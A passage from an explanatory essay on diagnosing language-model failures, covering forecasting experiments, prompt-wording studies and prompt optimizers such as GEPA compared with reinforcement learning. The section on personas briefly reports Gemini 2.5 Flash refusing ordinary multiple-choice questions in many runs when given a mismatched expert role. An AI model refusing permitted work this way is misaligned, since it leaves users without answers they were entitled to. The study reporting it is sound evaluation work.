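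The test also used only one trained reader, a version of GLM-4.5-Air, and drew all its questions from Polymarket and all its articles from one archive of English-language news. The ladder leaves out some losses from running a full agent, too. The original model scored 0.731 when it did its own research and forecast in a single run, worse than the 0.702 it got from frozen articles. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because an unusable answer received the worst possible score in the full run but counted as an even split in the swap test.

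### Missing facts or misreading?

The swap test measured how much one round of training improved each skill, not how large each gap was to begin with. The ladder's figures (0.060 for reading and 0.014 for searching) therefore don't show that reading matters about four times as much as searching once a model can search. Both agents also searched the same archive, so neither could find information missing from it.

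*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) compared models with a prediction market and reached nearly the opposite result. The researchers recorded what four commercial search services returned for 150 open questions in September 2026, and replayed the results to the models once the outcomes were known. Four models reading the same results scored between 0.217 and 0.244 on the ordinary Brier scale, while the market price did better, at 0.176. The researchers then took the 111 cases in which the models trailed the market by the most and had Gemini 3.8 Flash look for the fact that would have improved the forecast. By its analysis, public information that the models had not received accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading did.

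There were clear cases of both. One question asked whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. All four models read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, yet three of them gave probabilities between 43% and 60%, when the market probability was 6%. For a question about an album's first-week sales, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 copies. The market probability of more than 50,000 was 99%, and the album sold 61,000. The traders had probably seen sales tracking that was not in any indexed article.

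The three-to-one ratio is rough, because the model that assigned the causes knew the outcomes and was one of the four forecasters. But a separate calculation supports the same conclusion. The models' average forecast was as well calibrated as the market's but had only about half its *resolution*, the ability to give different probabilities to questions that turn out differently. Adjusting the finished probabilities can improve calibration, but it doesn't give the model any information about which albums will sell.

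### Four tests to run

Most people who use a language model have no market price to compare its answers with and no trained version to swap in, but they can run four simple tests on questions the model gets wrong.

| Test | Result | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarify the instructions | Much better | Unclear task | A better prompt |
| Supply the ideal documents | Much better | Missing facts | Retrieval or agentic search |
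| Supply the ideal documents | Still wrong | Poor use of facts, or a missing skill | A prompt that explains how to weigh the evidence, then training |
| Sample the same prompt many times | Answers vary widely | Unstable answers | A scaffold that averages or checks several attempts |
| Give a stronger model the same input | Much better | Poor use of facts, or a missing skill | The stronger model, or training |
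| Give a stronger model the same input | Just as bad | Unclear task or missing facts | The first two tests again |

**Clarifying the instructions** comes first because it takes little effort and an unclear task makes the other tests unreliable. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests using only tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and writing a reference solution to prove that each task can be solved. If a leading model fails a task on all 100 of 100 attempts, the task is usually broken. For example, some coding tasks required a script without specifying where to save it, but the grader looked for it in a particular place.

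Strong models can make an unclear prompt seem adequate by guessing what the user wants. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that models were 22.6% less accurate on a requirement, on average, when the prompt left it out. The reasoning model o3-mini guessed 44.7% of the missing requirements. But changing to a new version of a model hurt performance on unstated requirements almost twice as much as on stated ones.

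Errors caused by an unclear task can also look like poor reading. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) tested models on unusual medical cases and gave them the case report that contained the answer. For several leading models, over 40% of the errors that remained with the report came from doing a different task from the one asked, such as adding further treatments when the question asked for one step. A prompt that explicitly asks for a single step is worth trying before concluding that these models can't use a case report.

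**Supplying the ideal documents** means choosing by hand the passages that a perfect search would return. *Sufficient Context* (2024) provides a criterion for this choice by defining a context as sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer. If the model succeeds with these passages, its search was the problem. *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (2025) tested models on questions about a company's internal records. Scores generally rose when models received exactly the right evidence, but no model was perfect.

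Small models may gain very little from retrieval. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) examined 2,588 failures in which the prompt included a passage containing the answer. In 61% to 100% of them, depending on the model, the output had no meaningful overlap with the passage, as if the model had ignored it. Better search would not help such a model.

Stronger models tend to misjudge evidence in subtler ways. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) identifies three recurring errors in the research records of forecasting agents. The agents preferred unofficial reports to newer official statements, followed a public consensus that turned out to be wrong, and applied correct evidence to the wrong case. The same study suggests counting the pages an agent reads as a quick check for missing facts. Across eight models, pages read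 per question closely tracked the gain from search (a rank correlation of 0.83), while accuracy without search did not (0.24). Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without tools, but it read less than one page per question and gained less than average from search.

In forecasting, someone who doesn't know the outcome should choose the ideal documents. After an early election, the articles that predicted it look like the important ones. In the ForecastGym results, the four models had Brier scores of 0.120 to 0.140 where the evidence happened to point towards the eventual outcome, and 0.387 to 0.449 where it pointed the other way. Someone who knew the outcome would mostly pick evidence that pointed towards it, and almost any model would then seem to need only better search.

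**Sampling many times** shows how much of the error comes from instability. For the Brier score, the average score of the separate runs exactly equals the score of their average forecast plus the variance of the forecasts. Suppose five runs put X's chance of being elected at 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%. Their variance is 0.02, so the average forecast of 50% scores 0.02 better than a single run does on average, whether or not X wins. If all five runs had given 50%, averaging would gain nothing, and any error would have to come from something other than instability.

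When a task has a right answer, one success in several attempts is weak evidence of a model's ability if guessing could easily have produced it. Brooker (2026), in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, points out that a 20-sided die rolled 100 times will show a given number at least once 99.4% of the time. On a multiple-choice question with four options, five random guesses include the right answer 76% of the time. One success is much stronger evidence when a guess is very unlikely to work. *ContextBench* (2026) uses this to check whether a selection of program code contains enough to fix a bug. A strong model such as GPT-5 gets five attempts with only that code, and one repair that passes all the project's tests is enough to show that the selection suffices. Five failures would prove little, since the model might be unable to fix the bug even with sufficient code.

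**Trying a stronger model on the same input** shows whether the limit lies in the model or in its prompt and documents. In the swap test, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.623 (lower is better) on the same articles where the original GLM-4.5-Air scored 0.702. The articles therefore contained more than GLM-4.5-Air was using, and training it closed about three quarters of the gap.

The stronger model should also answer without the documents, because it may know more. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.079 higher than the original GLM-4.5-Air with the articles and 0.076 higher without them. GPT-5.6 Terra's knowledge cutoff was in February 2026, seven months after GLM-4.5-Air's release, and it may also have been less overconfident on questions it knew little about. How much the articles improved each model's score is a better measure of how well the models use the articles. The gain was 0.099 for the original GLM-4.5-Air,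 0.102 for GPT-5.6 Terra, 0.114 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.123 for the trained GLM-4.5-Air.

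## Writing prompts by hand

Rewording the prompt is the easiest fix, since it takes only some typing and a set of test questions to score the model's answers. A prompt can set out the task, the format of the answer, the criteria for a good answer and the order of the steps. But rewording can't supply facts the model lacks, such as news of a walkout.

### What the wording controls

The order in which a prompt asks for work matters because each token depends only on the text before it. Reasons written after a forecast can't affect it. The prompt can instead ask first how often country X has voted early, so that the figure is in the context when the model writes its probability.

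*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to work out how much water remains after someone mixes two drinks and spills a litre of one. Llama first gave the wrong answer, 16 litres. It then worked through the sum and reached the right answer, 15, but after several more lines of confused arithmetic it ended at 16 again.

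A model's score can depend heavily on the format of its answers. In the same study, a program graded school mathematics problems by looking for a number after four hash marks. Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, scored 3.0% when the prompt contained one worked example in that format. With an explicit instruction about the format, it scored 83.3%. Without the instruction, it scored 86.9% when a follow-up prompt asked for just the final number. The model had been solving most of the problems, but the program could not find the answers in its original responses.

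In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) also found that scores fell when the prompt no longer specified a format. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 100 times on each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions.

Often only the user knows the criteria. In the election question, for example, the prompt has to make clear that dissolving parliament before 1 June is not enough.

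### The 38-prompt forecasting experiment

Once the task and the format are clear, a cleverer prompt might still produce better forecasts. The broadest test of this is the 37-prompt experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, whose control prompt asked only for a probability in a fixed format. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B each answered 100 yes/no questions from ForecastBench once per prompt, without being able to search. The questions resolved in December 2024, after every model's knowledge cutoff.

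The 37 prompts came from research on language models, human forecasters and human judgment in general. Some told the model to reason step by step, some asked for base rates, and some offered money or pleaded. In the table below, the second column gives the average difference in Brier score from the control, and the third gives the estimate from the study's main statistical analysis. A negative number means a better score. The last column gives the forecasts' average distance from 50%, which was 13.4 points for the control.

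| Prompt | Difference from control | Main analysis | Distance from 50% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency: in how many of 100 similar cases would this happen? | −0.019 | −0.014 | 15.2 |
| Base rate first, then adjust | −0.016 | −0.011 | 15.9 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | −0.016 | −0.011 | 17.2 |
| Step back: name a general principle first | −0.015 | −0.011 | 15.1 |
| "You are a highly accurate superforecaster" | −0.006 | −0.001 | 17.1 |
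| "This is very important to my career" | 0.000 | +0.004 | 13.4 |
| Bayesian reasoning: start from a prior and update it | +0.025 | +0.030 | 19.9 |
| Propose five answers, evaluate them, select one | +0.028 | +0.033 | 17.5 |

In the main analysis, no prompt did better than the control, and two did worse, Bayesian reasoning and propose-evaluate-select. Those two also did worse in the simpler t-tests, but the frequency, base-rate and step-back prompts showed gains that remained significant after correction. Two of those three prompts asked for some kind of base rate.

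### Why the two analyses disagree

The t-tests count four models' answers to the same question as independent observations. If the four models' differences from the control always matched, there would be only 100 independent observations, and the frequency prompt's gain of 0.019 would be 1.7 standard errors from zero instead of the 3.3 in the t-test. The true figure is probably in between, so the gain may be real, but the t-test overstates the evidence for it.

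The main analysis is a mixed-effects model, normally the better method because it lets the differences vary by question and by language model. But each published estimate is about 0.005 higher than the simple difference for the same prompt, and the 37 estimates add up to almost exactly zero. That always happens when each prompt is compared with the average of all 37, and would be a coincidence if each were compared with a control. The analysis therefore seems to have compared each prompt with the average prompt, which beat the control by about 0.005.

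The p-values also look too high. The frequency prompt has a z-ratio of −2.563, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.010. The study lists 0.128 as the uncorrected value, but that is exactly what one round of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure gives. The "adjusted" value of 0.774 appears to come from a second round.

This is an inference from Schoenegger and colleagues' numbers, as they do not describe their analysis this way. If it is right, the main analysis shows only that no prompt was clearly better than the average prompt, even with a single correction, and some prompts may still have been better than the control. The t-tests are then the only direct comparison with the control, and they suggest but do not establish small gains from base rates. Bayesian reasoning and propose-evaluate-select rank last on both measures.

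### Bolder forecasts without better information

Bayesian reasoning is good advice for human forecasters, so its poor result was surprising. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing the underlying reasoning. The spread of the forecasts somewhat supports this.

If a forecast is a distance x from 50%, in a direction unrelated to the outcome, its expected Brier score is 0.25 + x², which is x² worse than a forecast of 50%. The average squared distance from 50% was about 0.063 for the Bayesian prompt and 0.036 for the control. If the extra distance carried no information, the Bayesian prompt's score should have been about 0.027 worse than the control's, and it was 0.025 worse.

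Moving forecasts away from 50% does no harm when there is good reason to do so. The step-by-step prompt moved them almost as far as propose-evaluate-select did, but the step-by-step prompt improved the score by 0.016.

Another prompt promised a $100 tip for a perfect forecast of 0% or 100%, and nothing for 50%. A forecaster paid this way does best by always answering 0% or 100%, so the tip is not a proper scoring rule. With this prompt, the models' forecasts were 2.6 points further from 50% than with the control prompt, and the Brier score was 0.002 worse.

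### Longer prompts

Real prompts usually combine several ideas, so Schoenegger and colleagues ran a second study with 18 longer prompts. Some combined the more successful prompts from the first study. Others came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's prompt-writing tools or from earlier forecasting papers. The researchers kept the same 100 questions and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, which write out hidden reasoning before they answer.

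Only one prompt differed from the control in the main analysis, and it was worse by 0.023. Experienced human forecasters wrote it for ForecastBench. It asks the model to turn the question into a statement, give odds that the statement is true, invent two or three related statements, work out how each would change the odds, and settle on a final figure. Forecasts made with this prompt averaged 50%, while each model's average across all the prompts was between about 41% and 45%.

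In the t-tests, six prompts appeared to beat the control by 0.011 to 0.017, including those from the two automatic prompt generators. None of these differences remained significant after correction. The test was also biased towards the combined prompts, because the researchers had chosen their ingredients for doing well on the same 100 questions. Results were similar for the reasoning models and the others.

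The second study's main analysis has the same odd pattern as the first, with the average prompt beating the control by about 0.008. Nearly any extra instruction may help a little, or the control's forecasts may have scored worse by chance on these 100 questions. Reusing the questions can't show which explanation is right.

### Human forecasting strategies on an older model

Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, had already tried to turn the habits of good human forecasters into prompts. They tested PaLM 2, a Google model whose pretraining data ended in July 2022, on 78 questions from Google's internal prediction market, where more than 2,000 employees trade with a virtual currency. Each strategy was a chain of prompts, with each step's output going into the next.

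| Forecaster | Brier score | Weighted Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Google employees' market | 0.133 | 0.175 |
| Basic prompt | 0.122 | 0.196 |
| Recent news headlines | 0.124 | 0.195 |
| Arguments for both sides | 0.155 | 0.216 |
| Base rates | 0.156 | 0.254 |
| Average of several personas | 0.171 | 0.186 |
| Breaking the event into steps | 0.190 | 0.205 |

No strategy improved on the basic prompt, which even beat the human market. This was probably because only about a quarter of the events happened and PaLM 2 tended to give low probabilities to everything, rather than because of skill. Pratt and colleagues tested for this tendency by asking each question in reverse, for example whether a candidate would *not* become president. The average probabilities for the event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but added up to about 86%. Asking the model for a rationale raised its probabilities,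 which worsened its score because most of the events did not happen.

The weighted score is the average of two Brier scores, one for events that happened and one for events that didn't. The market scored best on it. The weighted score is useful for exposing a bias but poor for choosing a prompt, because it is not a proper scoring rule. Each event that happened counts about three times as much as each that didn't, so someone who believes an event has a 25% chance gets the best expected score by forecasting 50%. The persona prompts may look good on this score simply because they raised the forecasts.

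The same effect could account for some of the gains in the 38-prompt experiment. The frequency prompt lowered the average forecast from 45.3% to 42.7%. If 35 of the 100 questions ended in "yes", lowering every forecast by that much would improve the score by about 0.005, or a quarter of the measured gain. An easy way to check for this is to test the prompt on reversed questions as well.

### Letting a model revise its own prompt

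People who write prompts by hand usually look at the model's mistakes and try again. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Self-Improve* (Kacholia, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Georgia, automated this process with nine models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Unlike the models in the 38-prompt experiment, these had news articles to read.

Each model started with the best prompt from Halawi and colleagues' forecasting system. After every five or ten questions, it received its forecasts, the outcomes, its Brier score and a summary of what had happened, then wrote a critique of its reasoning and a new prompt. This continued through 87 Metaculus questions, and Kacholia compared the first and last prompts on 49 others.

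No model improved significantly. In 13 of the 17 comparisons, the last prompt scored worse than the first, though chance could explain most of these drops. GPT-4o-mini did significantly worse, by 0.061 with updates every five questions and 0.041 with updates every ten. Its revised prompts had raised its forecasts by about nine and six points respectively, on questions where about half the events happened. The prompts also kept getting longer.

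With only 49 test questions, the experiment would probably not detect a gain smaller than about 0.04. The procedure also adopted each new prompt without checking that it scored better than the old one, whereas prompt optimizers test their candidates first.

### How far the forecasting results reach

In tests by Schoenegger and colleagues, rewording prompts did not reliably improve the forecasts of 2024 models working without a search tool. Their conclusion that prompting has a "minimal to nonexistent effect" on forecasting is broader than their data support.

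With 100 questions, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of 0.01, even with four models answering each one.

Many of the questions also left little for any prompt to improve. One asked whether the temperature at Clermont-Ferrand airport would be higher on 15 December 2024 than on 8 December, and another asked the same about an average interest rate. A person with a weather forecast or the latest rates could do well on these, but the models had neither, so the best they could do was stay close to 50%. Their forecasts were closer to 50% on questions from economic and financial databases than on other questions. The four models' overall Brier scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227, not far below the 0.25 of a forecaster who always says 50%. If no prompt can help on half the questions, a prompt that improves the score on the other half by 0.02 will improve the overall score by only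 0.01.

A prompt might help more once a model has evidence to weigh. Kacholia's result is a reason to doubt this, since those models had articles and still gained nothing from new instructions. But the test was small, and none of the new prompts were written by a person. It is still uncertain how much a carefully written forecasting prompt helps a current model with good search results.

### Step-by-step instructions and reasoning models

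The best-known prompting technique is *chain-of-thought* prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), which popularized it, suggested that it helps most when a task needs several steps of reasoning, the model is large, and making the model even larger brings little improvement by itself.

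Many models now reason in writing without being told to, which changes what the instruction can add. Pushkin and colleagues tested the phrase "Let's think step by step" on school mathematics problems. It raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, from 67.3% to 81.4%. The gains were smaller for Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematical reasoning (83.8% to 86.1%), and for Qwen2.5-7B (88.6% to 90.9%).

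Worked examples written by people lowered Mathstral's accuracy to at most 74.2%, almost ten points below its accuracy with no examples. With its own correct solutions as examples, Mathstral did nearly as well as with none (83.6% with 16 examples). The human-written solutions probably hurt accuracy by pushing the model into a terser, unfamiliar style. Llama, which reasoned less well without prompting, improved with the human-written examples and reached about 80%.

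These are small, older models, but Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found a related effect in 36 models, including a commercial flagship, Qwen4-Max. They measured the gain from a step-by-step instruction against two baselines. In one, they asked the model for only the final answer. In the other, they wrote the opening words of the answer and stopped the model after 16 more tokens, so it had no room to reason.

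With its reasoning mode off, Qwen4-Max gained 2.7 points on competition mathematics from the step-by-step instruction when the baseline prompt politely asked for no working, and 16.0 points when the baseline left no room for reasoning. The first gain was smaller because the model answered at length on 79% of the questions despite the request, so it already had most of the benefit of reasoning. The 2.7-point gain is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to add the instruction to an ordinary prompt.

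Flagship models from three leading developers now reason by default, and users can't switch this off, so telling them to think step by step probably adds even less. The gain also depends on the type of task. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, the median gain from step-by-step prompting was only 0.7 points.

Examples can accidentally suppress reasoning. When Ariel and colleagues showed models five sample questions with only the final answers, the share of long replies on school mathematics fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, and accuracy was 5.7 points lower than with the plain request. The same examples raised accuracy by 2.9 points over a baseline that gave the models no room to reason. They taught the models something about the task, but they also taught them to answer briefly, which lowered accuracy by more.

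### Personas, threats and tips

Guides from the main AI companies have recommended starting a prompt with a role, such as "You are a world-class Python developer". Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Pretend*, tested this advice on six models from OpenAI and Google. They used GPQA Diamond and 300 harder multiple-choice questions in engineering, law and chemistry, and ran each question 25 times per prompt.

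Expert roles did not reliably improve accuracy. The main exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gained up to about nine points on the second set, but its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed no such gain. Matching the expert to the subject did not help either. Roles with little knowledge, such as a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese, often reduced accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused in more than 10 of every 25 runs when given an expert role in the wrong subject, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise.

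Giving the model a role may still be useful for improving style. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, reported that in another study personas improved tone and readability but lowered factual accuracy, most of all in the models that follow instructions best.

Threats and bribes made no meaningful difference overall when Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested eight of them on five models in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*. The prompts included a threat to kick a puppy and an offer of a trillion-dollar tip. Another included a mock email warning that the model would be shut down unless it answered correctly. This lowered the scores of two Gemini models, which replied to the email instead of answering the question. The largest gain, about ten points, came from a story about a mother with cancer, but only with Gemini 2.0 Flash on engineering questions.

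The same study reports swings of up to 36 points between prompts on individual questions, but these are a weak reason to keep trying new wordings. With 25 runs per prompt, the measured difference between two prompts has a standard error of 14 points on a question that a model gets right half the time. A swing of about 36 points could well occur by chance somewhere among the 198 questions.

In the earlier Wharton test of GPT-4o, accuracy on some questions differed by up to 60 points between "Please answer" and "I order you to answer", in either direction. The test ran each prompt 100 times, which is enough to rule out luck. But the differences cancelled out over the full set, and nobody could have predicted which questions would benefit from the polite wording.

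### How sensitive current models are to wording

Older models could be very sensitive to small changes in a prompt. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews work from 2024 in which accuracy differed by up to 76 points between prompt formats with the same meaning. In another test, the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat were 45 points apart.

Larger models may be less sensitive to prompt wording, but the evidence is mixed. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) reviews one study that found larger models comparatively steady and another in which even strong models did much worse with the least favourable wording. In the Llama-2 family, sensitivity rose slightly with size.

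In *Brittlebench* (2026), typos and changes in spacing lowered accuracy by several points even in the largest models tested. Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much as open-weight models, although it handled irrelevant padding around the prompt well. These losses are small next to 76 points, but they are larger than the typical gain from a persona or a tip. Cleaning up the text that goes into a prompt may therefore be a better use of time than writing a cleverer opening line.

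Changing the instructions may affect reasoning models less than other models. In Kacholia's experiment, when GPT-4o-mini updated its prompt every five questions, all 18 revised prompts gave significantly different Brier scores from the first. For the reasoning model o3-mini, only one of 18 did. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also a reasoning model, one of 18 did with updates every five questions, but seven of nine did with updates every ten.

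## Searching for better prompts automatically

A *prompt optimizer* is a program that proposes prompts, scores them on questions with known answers and keeps the best ones. It can try far more versions than a person would. It also checks each version before adopting it, unlike the self-revising models in Kacholia's experiment.

### How GEPA revises a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced an optimizer that learns from written diagnoses of a system's mistakes. The system may contain several prompts, such as one for writing search queries and one for answering. The user supplies a starting version of each prompt, a set of training questions, a separate set of validation questions and a way to score answers. GEPA then repeats five steps:

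1. It picks a candidate from a pool, which at first holds only the starting version.
2. It runs the system on three training questions and saves the traces, meaning the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. The scoring program returns a score and, where possible, a comment, such as a list of the documents that the system failed to find.
3. It gives one of the prompts, the traces and the comments to a language model, which works out what went wrong and writes a new version of the prompt.
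4. It runs the system with the new prompt on the same three questions. If the average score has not improved, it discards the new prompt.
5. Otherwise, it scores the new candidate on all the validation questions and adds it to the pool.

GEPA runs until it has used its budget of attempts, where an attempt is one run of the system on one question. It then returns the candidate with the highest average score on the validation questions.

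In step 1, GEPA keeps every candidate that has the top score on at least one validation question, unless another candidate is at least as good on every question and better on at least one. It then picks one at random, with probability proportional to the number of questions on which it has the top score. Always picking the candidate with the best average tends to get the search stuck refining one idea. In a test on four tasks, GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, against 6.1 for always revising the top scorer.

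One task, PUPA, shows what the revisions look like. The system has to rewrite a user's private query so that an outside model can help without learning personal details. The score combines the quality of the help with how little personal information the rewritten query contains. The starting prompt, two sentences asking for a "privacy-preserving request", scored 82.3 on the validation questions with GPT-4.1 Mini.

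An early revision told the model to first work out whether the user wanted a translation, advice or something else, and to generalize or leave out locations, dates, names and web addresses. The score rose to 91.0. A later revision added that requests about fictional characters should say the characters are fictional. It also gave the example of writing "an interdisciplinary health minor" instead of the course code "HHV", which looks like a detail from a training question. That version scored 94.4.

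### Written lessons or worked examples

MIPROv2, an optimizer from 2024, searches for worked examples as well as instructions. In the version that Agrawal and colleagues ran, it drafts 18 candidate instructions and 18 sets of examples that the system has already answered correctly. It then uses Bayesian optimization to choose which combinations to try. A statistical model estimates which combinations are promising, and its estimates are updated after each score. MIPROv2 does not analyze the failures to find their causes.

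The difference shows in the prompts that the two optimizers wrote for one step of HotpotQA, the set of Wikipedia questions. In that step, the model writes a second search query after reading a summary of the first results. The prompt started as "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query."

MIPROv2 produced a general paragraph about refining queries, followed by worked examples. In one, the summary names a footballer's team but not its league, so the example query asks for the league. GEPA produced a page of rules. One rule is to search for a broader or related topic that the first search missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

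GPT-4.1 Mini scored 38% on HotpotQA with the starting prompts, 58% with MIPROv2's and 69% with GEPA's. Across six tasks, MIPROv2 raised scores by an average of 5.6 points and GEPA by 12.2. GEPA's prompts were also up to nine times shorter, because MIPROv2's include worked examples.

GEPA's standing instructions tell the revising model to include "niche and domain specific factual information about the task", so a GEPA prompt can contain facts as well as better wording. In an early experiment, GPT-4o wrote code for an AMD chip and was scored on how much of the chip's vector hardware the code used. It averaged 4.3% when it could only correct its own errors, 16.3% with passages retrieved from technical manuals, and 26.9% with a single GEPA prompt and no retrieval. However, GEPA had retrieved manual sections that matched the compiler's error messages while searching for that prompt. It had also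 searched on the same tasks used for scoring, so the result does not show how well the prompt would work on new ones.

### The case that prompts can beat reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues also tested GEPA against GRPO, the RL method that compares attempts at the same question, on six tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task. The scores below are percentages on test questions.

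| Task | Starting prompts | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining Wikipedia articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (finding articles to check a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following exact output rules) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
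| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks, by about 6 points on average and 19 on HotpotQA. (The paper's summary gives "up to 20%".) Nearly all of that average lead came from the two tasks that involve searching Wikipedia, and on the other four GEPA led by an average of 0.7 points.

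The paper's figure of "up to 35x fewer" attempts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts. It kept searching after that, since nobody can know during the search whether a better prompt will turn up. Counting all attempts, GEPA used about a sixth as many as GRPO on average.

### How strong was the RL baseline?

GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA, where a better prompt gained 20. RL that learns so little is more likely to have stopped too early than to have reached its limit. The setup was modest:

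- Each task had at most 150 training questions, and AIME had only 45.
- Training ran for 500 steps, with 12 attempts at each of four questions per step.
- The researchers trained a small set of added weights (LoRA) instead of the whole model.
- They accumulated gradients over 20 steps before each update. If these are the same steps as the 500, the weights changed only 25 times.

Agrawal and colleagues tried several settings for GRPO by hand. They also trained all the weights on a simplified version of HoVer and found a similar gap, so LoRA is probably not the main reason for the gap.

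GEPA also had more information to learn from. On HotpotQA and HoVer, the two tasks where it led by the most, the comments listed the documents that the system still had to find, while GRPO received only a number. This is a real advantage of learning through text, since ordinary RL can't use such comments. But GEPA's lead is likely to be smaller when the scoring program returns only "right" or "wrong".

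### A longer run of RL reverses the order

RL did much better in a second paper that Agrawal worked on, *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026). The experiments again used Qwen3 8B, this time with its reasoning mode on. The tasks included CodeIO, in which the model predicts the output of a Python function, and HoVer-hard, in which it reads a claim and the results of a first search, then writes one follow-up query to find the remaining articles.

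The paper's own method improves the prompts and the weights together. After every six steps of RL, GEPA revises a set of eight prompts to suit the current weights. The model then attempts each training problem once with each prompt, and RL updates the weights. The scores are percentages on held-out questions.

| Method | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 22.8 | 2.6 |
| Base model with a GEPA prompt | 30.2 | 10.1 |
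| RL | 41.4 | 19.7 |
| GEPA prompt first, then RL with that prompt fixed | 41.5 | 19.3 |
| Prompts and weights improved together | 43.7 | 22.9 |

The GEPA prompt produced about two fifths of the gain that RL did. Starting RL from that prompt made no real difference to the final score, so the model seems to have learned through RL whatever the prompt provided. Giving GEPA many more attempts before RL did not help on HoVer-hard either.

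Improving the prompt and the weights together added two or three points over RL alone, but the resulting model has to keep using the prompt it was trained with. In a separate comparison on CodeIO, weights trained this way scored 43.1% with their prompt and 25.1% without it, while ordinary RL scored 38.1%.

How much of the gain comes from the prompt and how much from the weights also depends on the task. On a set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 47.2%, and almost all of the gain came from the weights. Tiwari and colleagues suggest this was because the starting model for that task, which they had trained themselves, was worse at following instructions.

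### What would reconcile the two papers

The clearest difference is the RL budget. Tiwari and colleagues gave their model 256 attempts per step and compared the CodeIO scores at step 1,100, after about 280,000 attempts. That is nearly 12 times GRPO's budget in the GEPA paper. Both results could be right if prompts improve quickly and then level off, while RL starts slowly and goes further.

A side experiment by Tiwari and colleagues fits this explanation. A smaller model had to find a path through an artificial network of numbered points, a task on which it almost never succeeded at first. With RL alone, its success rate stayed near zero for about 250 steps, or 64,000 attempts. With GEPA's prompts, it began to succeed after about 50 steps. If the researchers had stopped at 24,000 attempts, RL would have seemed useless. The delay may be shorter on ordinary tasks, because RL starts especially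 slowly when a model almost never succeeds.

The papers differ in other ways too. The GEPA paper tested HoVer with a system that used several prompts and up to three rounds of search, and it started at 35.3%. The HoVer-hard test used a single prompt and started at 2.6%, so the scores are not comparable. The starting prompts in the GEPA paper were also very bare, so any explanation of the task could add a lot. Tiwari and colleagues used a much stronger model, GPT-5.2, to write the revisions.

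A direct test would run GEPA and RL on the same system, such as the HotpotQA one, from a decent hand-written prompt, and track test accuracy until both stop improving. If RL overtakes GEPA after 24,000 attempts, the disagreement comes only from the number of attempts allowed. If RL still trails after 250,000, prompts have a lasting advantage on search tasks with informative comments. For now, GEPA looks like the better choice for someone who can run a few thousand attempts, and RL for someone who can run hundreds of thousands and train the model.

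### Overfitting to the training questions

An optimizer can raise its score by putting answers to the training questions into the prompt. In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on competition mathematics with Qwen3-4B, searching on the 2024 AIME exam and testing on the 2025 exam. The resulting prompt had a passage about line segments of length one that run from the x-axis to the y-axis, which is little use for most other problems. Accuracy on the 2025 exam was 46.9% with the prompt and 47.0% without it.

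The same study shows how overfitting grows as the training set shrinks. On IFBench, the researchers used RL to train a model that writes prompts and kept the answering model's weights fixed.

| Training questions | Gain on the training questions (points) | Accuracy on test questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (no optimized prompt) | – | 35.0% |
| 64 | 15 | 39.5% |
| 16 | 18 | 37.4% |
| 4 | 25 | 35.7% |
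| 1 | 38 | 35.4% |

With one question, the training gain was largest, but almost none of it carried over to the test. Anyone choosing by training score alone would have picked the worst of the four optimized prompts.

### Why more questions can also hurt

On mathematics, by contrast, Gao and colleagues found that training on all 30 questions of the 2024 exam brought no improvement, even on those questions.

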